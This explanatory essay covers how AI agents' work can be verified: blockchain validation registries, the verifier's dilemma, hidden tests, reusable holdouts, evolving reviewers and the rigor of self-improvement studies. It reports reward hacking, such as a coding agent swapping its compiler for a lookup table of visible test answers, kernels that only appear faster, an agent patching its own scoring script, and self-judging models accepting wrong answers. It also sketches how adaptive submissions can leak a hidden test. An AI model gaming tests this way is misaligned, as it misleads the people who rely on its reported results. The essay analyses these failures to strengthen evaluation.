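Somebody has to run these checks, and others need a reason to believe the report. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the report and that nobody has altered it since. If the report includes a hash (a short code calculated from the contents) of the routine and the test, the publisher can't swap in another routine afterwards. A checker can still sign a false report. The signature links that report to a key, but this is little help if the checker can get a new key for free.

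Trusted hardware provides stronger evidence. Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there, so a publisher could run the fake-server test on its own machine and still give others good evidence that the run took place. Anyone relying on that evidence would have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken this kind of protection several times. The processor would also sign an equally valid statement for a run of `console.log('ok')`, which tests nothing.

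Staked re-execution instead relies on a deposit, which the worker or checker loses if someone shows that the reported result is wrong. In a post in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer describes AgentChain, a system that works this way. A worker locks up collateral and returns a result, which anyone can dispute within a set period. The two sides then repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the system can check with little computation, and the loser forfeits the deposit. According to the post, 11 rounds are enough for four billion steps. This is plausible if each round divides the remaining steps by eight, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion.

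Rerunning work to check it is most reliable when the same input always gives the same output, as with a fake server. A language model may answer the same prompt differently, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the first report was false.

### The validation registry of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for finding and checking agents through the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. One registry lists agents' identities, another stores feedback from clients, and a third records checks of agents' work.

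The validation registry is essentially a public noticeboard. To have the retry routine checked, its publisher would name a validator and post a link to the files and a hash of them. The validator would then rerun the job and post a result from 0 to 100. The validator could be one trusted company, a committee, or a service that stakes a deposit. The standard also allows checks based on trusted hardware or on cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly.

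A permanent public record would make it harder to hide a failed check. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* describes such a record, but it lets only the owner or operator of the agent being checked request the check and choose the validator. A dishonest publisher could choose a friend or another of its own accounts. Readers can ignore results from validators they don't trust, but they have to know which validators to trust. The standard leaves payments and penalties to whatever system each validator uses.

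The proposal is still a draft, according to its official page and an undated CryptoSlate article, but its identity and reputation registries have been running since early 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied those two registries on three blockchains until 13 May 2026. They found no working deployment of the validation registry on any of the three, so there was no use to measure.

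Their results for the other two registries suggest what could go wrong if validators were as cheap to invent as reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
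| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account for almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues also found that few feedback records were tied to a verifiable interaction. They identified fake reviewers from patterns of coordination, so some flagged accounts may be genuine.

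Registrations have continued to grow. A later edition of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, though it describes patterns that inflate this number, such as one wallet registering many agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback. These figures don't measure whether anyone has independently rerun an agent's work.

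### Why checkers may not check

Checking takes work, and a checker who skips it usually gets away with it. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer*. They studied blockchains such as Ethereum, where computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions. Miners were supposed to check the programs in each other's blocks, but *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) explains that they earned rewards only for adding blocks, not for checking. A miner that skipped checking a slow program got a head start on the next block.

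If every miner reasons this way, a false result can enter the ledger even though thousands of machines could have caught it. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), this problem caused a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the network.

Paying for reports creates a different problem, because checkers may report checks they never ran. Suppose running a test costs c, a share b of the jobs are faulty, and someone later exposes a wrong approval with probability d. The checker then loses L. If the payment is the same for every report, running the test is worthwhile only when:

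b × d × L > c

If a check costs 1 credit, 5% of jobs are faulty and the chance of exposure is 10%, L must exceed 200 credits to make checking worthwhile. If only 1% of jobs are faulty, L must exceed 1,000 credits. Checkers therefore have the least reason to check when nearly all the work is good, so a few cheats can then get through easily.

Adding checkers doesn't necessarily help, since each faces the same choice. *Flow* (2019), which describes another blockchain, points out that the problem remains even when workers and checkers aren't colluding. Its solution is to make checkers prove they know confidential information from the computation. This would stop checkers from approving results blindly, though perhaps not if the worker gave them the information.

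An operator can also plant faulty jobs. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that deliberately invalid blocks could make skipping checks worse for a verifier than doing them. In the example, if 5% of jobs are planted and the operator catches every wrong approval of one, L only has to exceed 20 credits. The planted jobs have to look ordinary, and a checker must not be able to escape the penalty by taking a new identity.

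EvoMap is exposed to false reports because it pays for validation reports. Ye and colleagues don't say how the Hub sets the payment or describe any proof that the checker ran the commands. Where a Gene has only trivial commands, a checker who reports "passed" without running them will almost always be right. Skipping these runs does no harm, since they wouldn't have revealed anything, but EvoMap could be paying for them. Planted jobs would need a real test and a faulty routine, such as the fake-server test with a routine that gives up after one attempt.

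EvoMap may not need outside checkers for much of this work, because its central server, the Hub, could rerun the tests itself. About 272,000 Genes in the crawl had commands, and one machine could run them all in roughly a month at ten seconds each. Trying ten mutants for each of the about 126,000 Genes with nontrivial tests would take another five months on one machine, or about three days on 50. The Hub could reduce the computation by checking work only when another agent first asks for it. These times are guesses, and the Hub would need to isolate strangers' code and supply the libraries it requires.

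Some work is also unsafe to repeat. Ye and colleagues mention an asset that tells an agent how to buy a gift from an online marketplace. Each rerun on the real marketplace would buy another gift, so a checker would first have to build a fake marketplace. The result would then depend on how closely the fake marketplace resembled the real one.

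## Hidden tests and evaluators that change

An agent that can read a test can tailor its work to it, and rerunning the test on another machine won't expose this. An agent can cheat even on a test that kills every mutant if it can copy the expected answers. Designers can make such cheating harder with a hidden test, whose content and results the agent can't see.

Suppose the designers of the bug-fixing agent write two sets of tests for the same fifty bugs, a visible set that the agent can run while it works and a hidden set that uses different inputs. A variant that returns canned answers passes the visible tests for 40 bugs but fails the hidden ones. The harness keeps this variant if it selects on the visible score, but on the hidden score it selects a variant that really fixes 24 bugs.

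Hiding every test would leave the agent with little to learn from, so it makes sense to let it search with a detailed signal and to select its work with a different one.

### Two scores in AIDE²

AIDE², Weco's system for improving a research agent, separates the two signals with a pair of nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent edits code for a task, runs it and reads a public score. When it has spent a fixed amount of money, it hands in one solution. The harness scores that solution on private data and averages the private scores over all T tasks to get the agent's grade:

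g = (private score on task 1 + … + private score on task T) / T

In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the harness uses this grade to decide which rewrites to accept. Over 100 versions, the main run accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent Weco's engineers built by hand scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

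Selecting on the private grade changed which rewrites survived. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the harness rejected had a higher public score than the best version at the time. A harness that used the public score would have had reason to accept them all, though some may have been real improvements that scored poorly on the private data by chance.

However, the separation was incomplete. The research agent never saw the private scores, but the outer-loop agent read the grades of earlier versions before it wrote the next one, so it was searching with the same signal that the harness used for selection.

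The final agent also contains a patch to the private scoring script for one task. The script used to fail every test case whenever one failed, and the patch stops this. Srikanth and colleagues describe it as a repair, which seems fair. But an agent that can repair a scoring script may also be able to tamper with it, and the patch could account for part of the rise in the grade.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had not been used in selection. The table gives each mean score and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

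| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

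The final agent beat the starting agent on each of the four benchmarks by at least 2.5 standard errors, which is good evidence of real improvement. Its advantage over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. Those two agents are practically tied on FML-Bench and differ by about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and the weather benchmark is a single task that each agent attempted three times.

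### Did reward hacking fall?

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a kind of task the run had never used. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and could see how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself, but in training it either kept less than half of that speedup or crashed.

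There were 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The published percentages convert to these counts:

| Agent | Rate | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The final agent hacked in nine fewer cases than the starting agent. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for this fall would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points, so the rate probably fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The final agent hacked in only three fewer cases than the human-built agent, which could easily be chance. The same kernel may appear in several training programs, which would make these results even less certain. But every agent was tested on the same 38 cases, so counting how many changed from hacking to not hacking, and how many changed the other way, could give a more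 precise estimate.

The measure may count some honest work as hacking. If a kernel accounts for a tenth of the training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 5%. An agent could also lower its hack rate by failing to speed up kernels at all, since a kernel that is no faster can't count as a hack.

Even if the fall is real, its cause is unknown. The final agent's prompts tell the model that private data will decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalize, which might be enough to reduce hacking. Selection on the private grade might also have helped. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which rewrites were responsible. A second set of runs that selected on the public score would be a useful comparison. Weco has a commercial interest in the result because the human-built agent is its production system.

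### Agents that pass every visible test

Other research from Weco shows how little a visible score can reveal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine features in ways that the written specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and group the results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure of reward hacking is the difference in pass rates:

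gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

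The clearest cheat appeared when an agent had to build a compiler for the C programming language. In one run, it first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and replaced its own compiler with a program that only looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept it because selection was based on the visible score; selection on the hidden tests would have kept the real compiler. The case meets all three conditions for evolutionary cheating.

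Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Calling the entire gap reward hacking is misleading, because combining features is harder than handling them one at a time. If three features each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, a query that needs all three works only 73% of the time, so a program that doesn't cheat would still have a gap of 17 points. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a program is good or that it doesn't cheat, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

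Zhao and colleagues tested another C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, and on SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs instead of rejecting them. The standard collection contained only valid programs. This flaw could arise without any cheating by the agent, and the hidden tests caught it only because somebody had thought to include invalid programs.

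Letting agents see harder tests had mixed results as a remedy. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

An earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, used different tasks and older models. The visible score improved but the hidden one didn't in 73.8% of attempts to speed up kernels and 46.8% of attempts at other optimization problems. The researchers also had agents review their own search for signs of cheating. In the best setting, this lowered the rate of such attempts on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on the other problems from 44.1% to 64.8%. The appendix's definition of reward hacking differs from the one used for AIDE², so the kernel rates aren't comparable.

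### How a hidden test wears out

Each time someone uses a hidden test to choose between variants, the result reveals a little about the test. If all the variants exist before anyone sees a result, this matters surprisingly little. Suppose each variant attempts n independent test items. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a variant's measured success rate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of k variants is at most k times as large. Setting that total to 5% and solving for ε gives:

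ε = √[ln(2k/0.05) / (2n)]

For 100 variants and 500 items, ε is about 0.091, so with at least 95% probability, all 100 measured rates are within about 9 percentage points of the true rates.

| Variants fixed in advance | Error with 500 items | Error with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 9.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 10,000 | 11.4 points | 5.7 points |

A self-improving agent violates the assumption behind this table, because it writes each variant after learning how earlier ones scored. Suppose a cheat submits 100 sheets of random answers to a hidden test of 500 yes-or-no questions, and learns only each sheet's total score. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that all the sheets would now score at least 50% on these 500 questions. It then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets.

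The combined sheet should get about 64% of the hidden questions right but only 50% of new ones, because the cheat uses no knowledge of the subject. This 14-point error exceeds the 9 points in the table because the final sheet depends on the earlier scores. Each of the 100 sheets can end up reversed or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible final sheets. A bound that covered them all would be about 27 points.

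The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits how much each answer reveals about the hidden data. A program compares a variant's score on visible data with its score on hidden data. If the two are close, the program returns the visible score, which the agent already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. With a threshold of 3 points, a variant that scores 54% on visible data and 53% on hidden data gets back 54%. A variant that scores 80% and 48% gets back roughly 48% and uses up one unit. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the agent can't work out the hidden score by testing where the answers change. When the budget runs out, the designers need fresh hidden data.

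The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in the same year, is a simpler rule for leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new best score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of 3 points, most random answer sheets would leave the leaderboard unchanged, because their scores typically fall within about 2 points of 50%. The cheat would learn very little about which sheets to reverse.

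The Ladder also hides small improvements. The seven accepted rewrites in AIDE² raised the grade by a total of 0.075. With a step of 0.03, the Ladder could have registered at most two increases over that range. Its mathematical guarantee is fairly weak for small tests, because halving the error takes about eight times as many test items.

On an open network such as EvoMap, an operator could get around a limit on submissions by opening more accounts.

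In practice, reusing a test often does less damage than the theoretical worst case. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites studies of a popular image benchmark and of machine-learning contests that found less overfitting than the theory allows. It also cites REUSE, an acceptance rule for self-improving systems that reduced the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments.

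Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculate that if none of 99 proposals were better than the starting system, a gate that accepted every new high score would still accept 4.2 of them on average through luck. They assume that the scoring errors are independent and have the same distribution. AIDE² accepted seven, not far above this average. If each grade had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the expected gain from luck alone would be about 0.075, the same as the gain in the run. The scores on the outside benchmarks are therefore much better evidence of improvement than the rising grade.

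### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Changing the evaluator during the run is another way to keep a test useful. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) does this with evaluators that are themselves agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because the species around them do.

In the coding version, each variant contains a coder, a reviewer that judges the coder's work, and an agent that can edit both. The search then works as follows:

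1. For a period called an epoch, the harness freezes one reviewer, which grades the work of every coder.
2. Meanwhile, the harness scores new reviewers on a fixed set of code changes that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best score on this set takes over.
4. The harness erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, and rescores old variants only when the search returns to them.

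Erasing the scores prevents a variant from keeping its place because a reviewer that is no longer in use scored it highly. The fixed set, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor, also stops the system from choosing its reviewers purely by their own judgment.

On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best coder from this search passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. The published percentages fit 112 attempts, so the coders probably passed 92 and 84, a difference that could be chance. Both searches also used the benchmark's own tests, so the reviewer was only an additional signal. On Polyglot, the results were 71.7% and 69.9%.

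Evaluators matter more where no automatic test exists. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, evolving reviewers guided the writers, and the share of papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. It is much less clear that the papers became better science, because the panel may share the biases of the reviewers that guided the search.

The anchor can also become less reliable with reuse, since the system compares new reviewers on the same examples at every checkpoint. Iacob and colleagues show that if each reviewer's measured score on the anchor is within η of its true score, a replacement can be worse than the old reviewer by at most 2η. With 500 examples and 100 reviewers fixed in advance, η could be about 9 points, so the guarantee would allow a loss of up to 18 points. That is a worst case, but it suggests that small gains in a reviewer's score are weak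 evidence of improvement unless the anchor is large.

A more serious problem is that the anchor may not resemble the agents' work. A reviewer could do well on human-written code and papers but miss the faults in work by agents that have learned to please reviewers. Iacob and colleagues partly address this by collecting papers and code changes that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. In their paper-writing experiment, this produced reviewers that were equally strict with AI and human papers. But if some of the accepted papers were good, the rule rewards reviewers for rejecting them. Chen and colleagues say in their survey that it's an open question whether improving evaluators within the loop stabilizes it or compounds its biases.

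### More convincing wrong answers

An evaluator with no external check can fail quickly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model judged without access to the correct answers, which Zhou used to measure the results.

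Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers on a test of 1,319 problems, although only 20.9% of all answers were correct. After two rounds of training, it accepted 93.8%, while accuracy was 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed relative to accuracy. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

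The size of the effect depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The difference can never exceed 1 − a, because a judge can only overrate answers that are wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the difference was only about 9 to 13 points. The difference between 94% and 20% is therefore an example of what can happen on tasks that a model usually gets wrong.

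Adding more judges helped only somewhat, evidently because judges from different companies can find the same wrong answers plausible. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. The panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three training runs, up from 44% before training.

A change in procedure worked much better. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, and then accept only an exact match. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer. A wrong answer passes only if the judge independently reaches the same wrong answer. The procedure requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that are easy to compare, so it would be hard to use for a scientific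 paper, or for a software repair that could take many correct forms.

Zhou's results don't contradict those of Iacob and colleagues, whose reviewers had to do well on examples with known verdicts. But within an epoch, agents still compete for high scores from a frozen reviewer, and Zhou's model learned to write convincing errors in the same situation. Those examples would expose a reviewer fooled by such errors only if they included errors of that kind.

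### What published studies report

Claims of self-improvement are only as reliable as the evaluation behind them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies that ran and evaluated an improvement loop, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. The table gives the share of those 90 that report each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Studies out of 90 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 81 | 90% |
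| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 | 60% |
| Separate evaluation across rounds | 39 | 43% |
| Comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 | 37% |
| Separate evaluation of two or more complete runs | 20 | 22% |
| Control run with random or missing feedback | 17 | 19% |

The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. Among the self-improvement studies in this checked sample, 45% used tasks not used in selection, and 14% evaluated two or more runs. Repeated runs were therefore also rare in the checked sample, though it is small. A system might still have passed a control that its study left out.

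Evaluators that change are a particular concern because scores can rise when the standard becomes easier. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system altered its own evaluator, scoring guidelines or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

Evidence is weakest for the claim that a system has become better at improving itself. A later version may produce better agents only because it starts from a better one. To rule this out, researchers have to give the earlier and later versions the same starting systems and equal budgets. Of the 26 studies that claimed a system had become better at improving itself, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four made this one.

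Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test with AIDE². They let version 47 and the human-built agent each drive the outer loop from the same starting agent, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-built agent. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that settling it with more runs would be prohibitively expensive.
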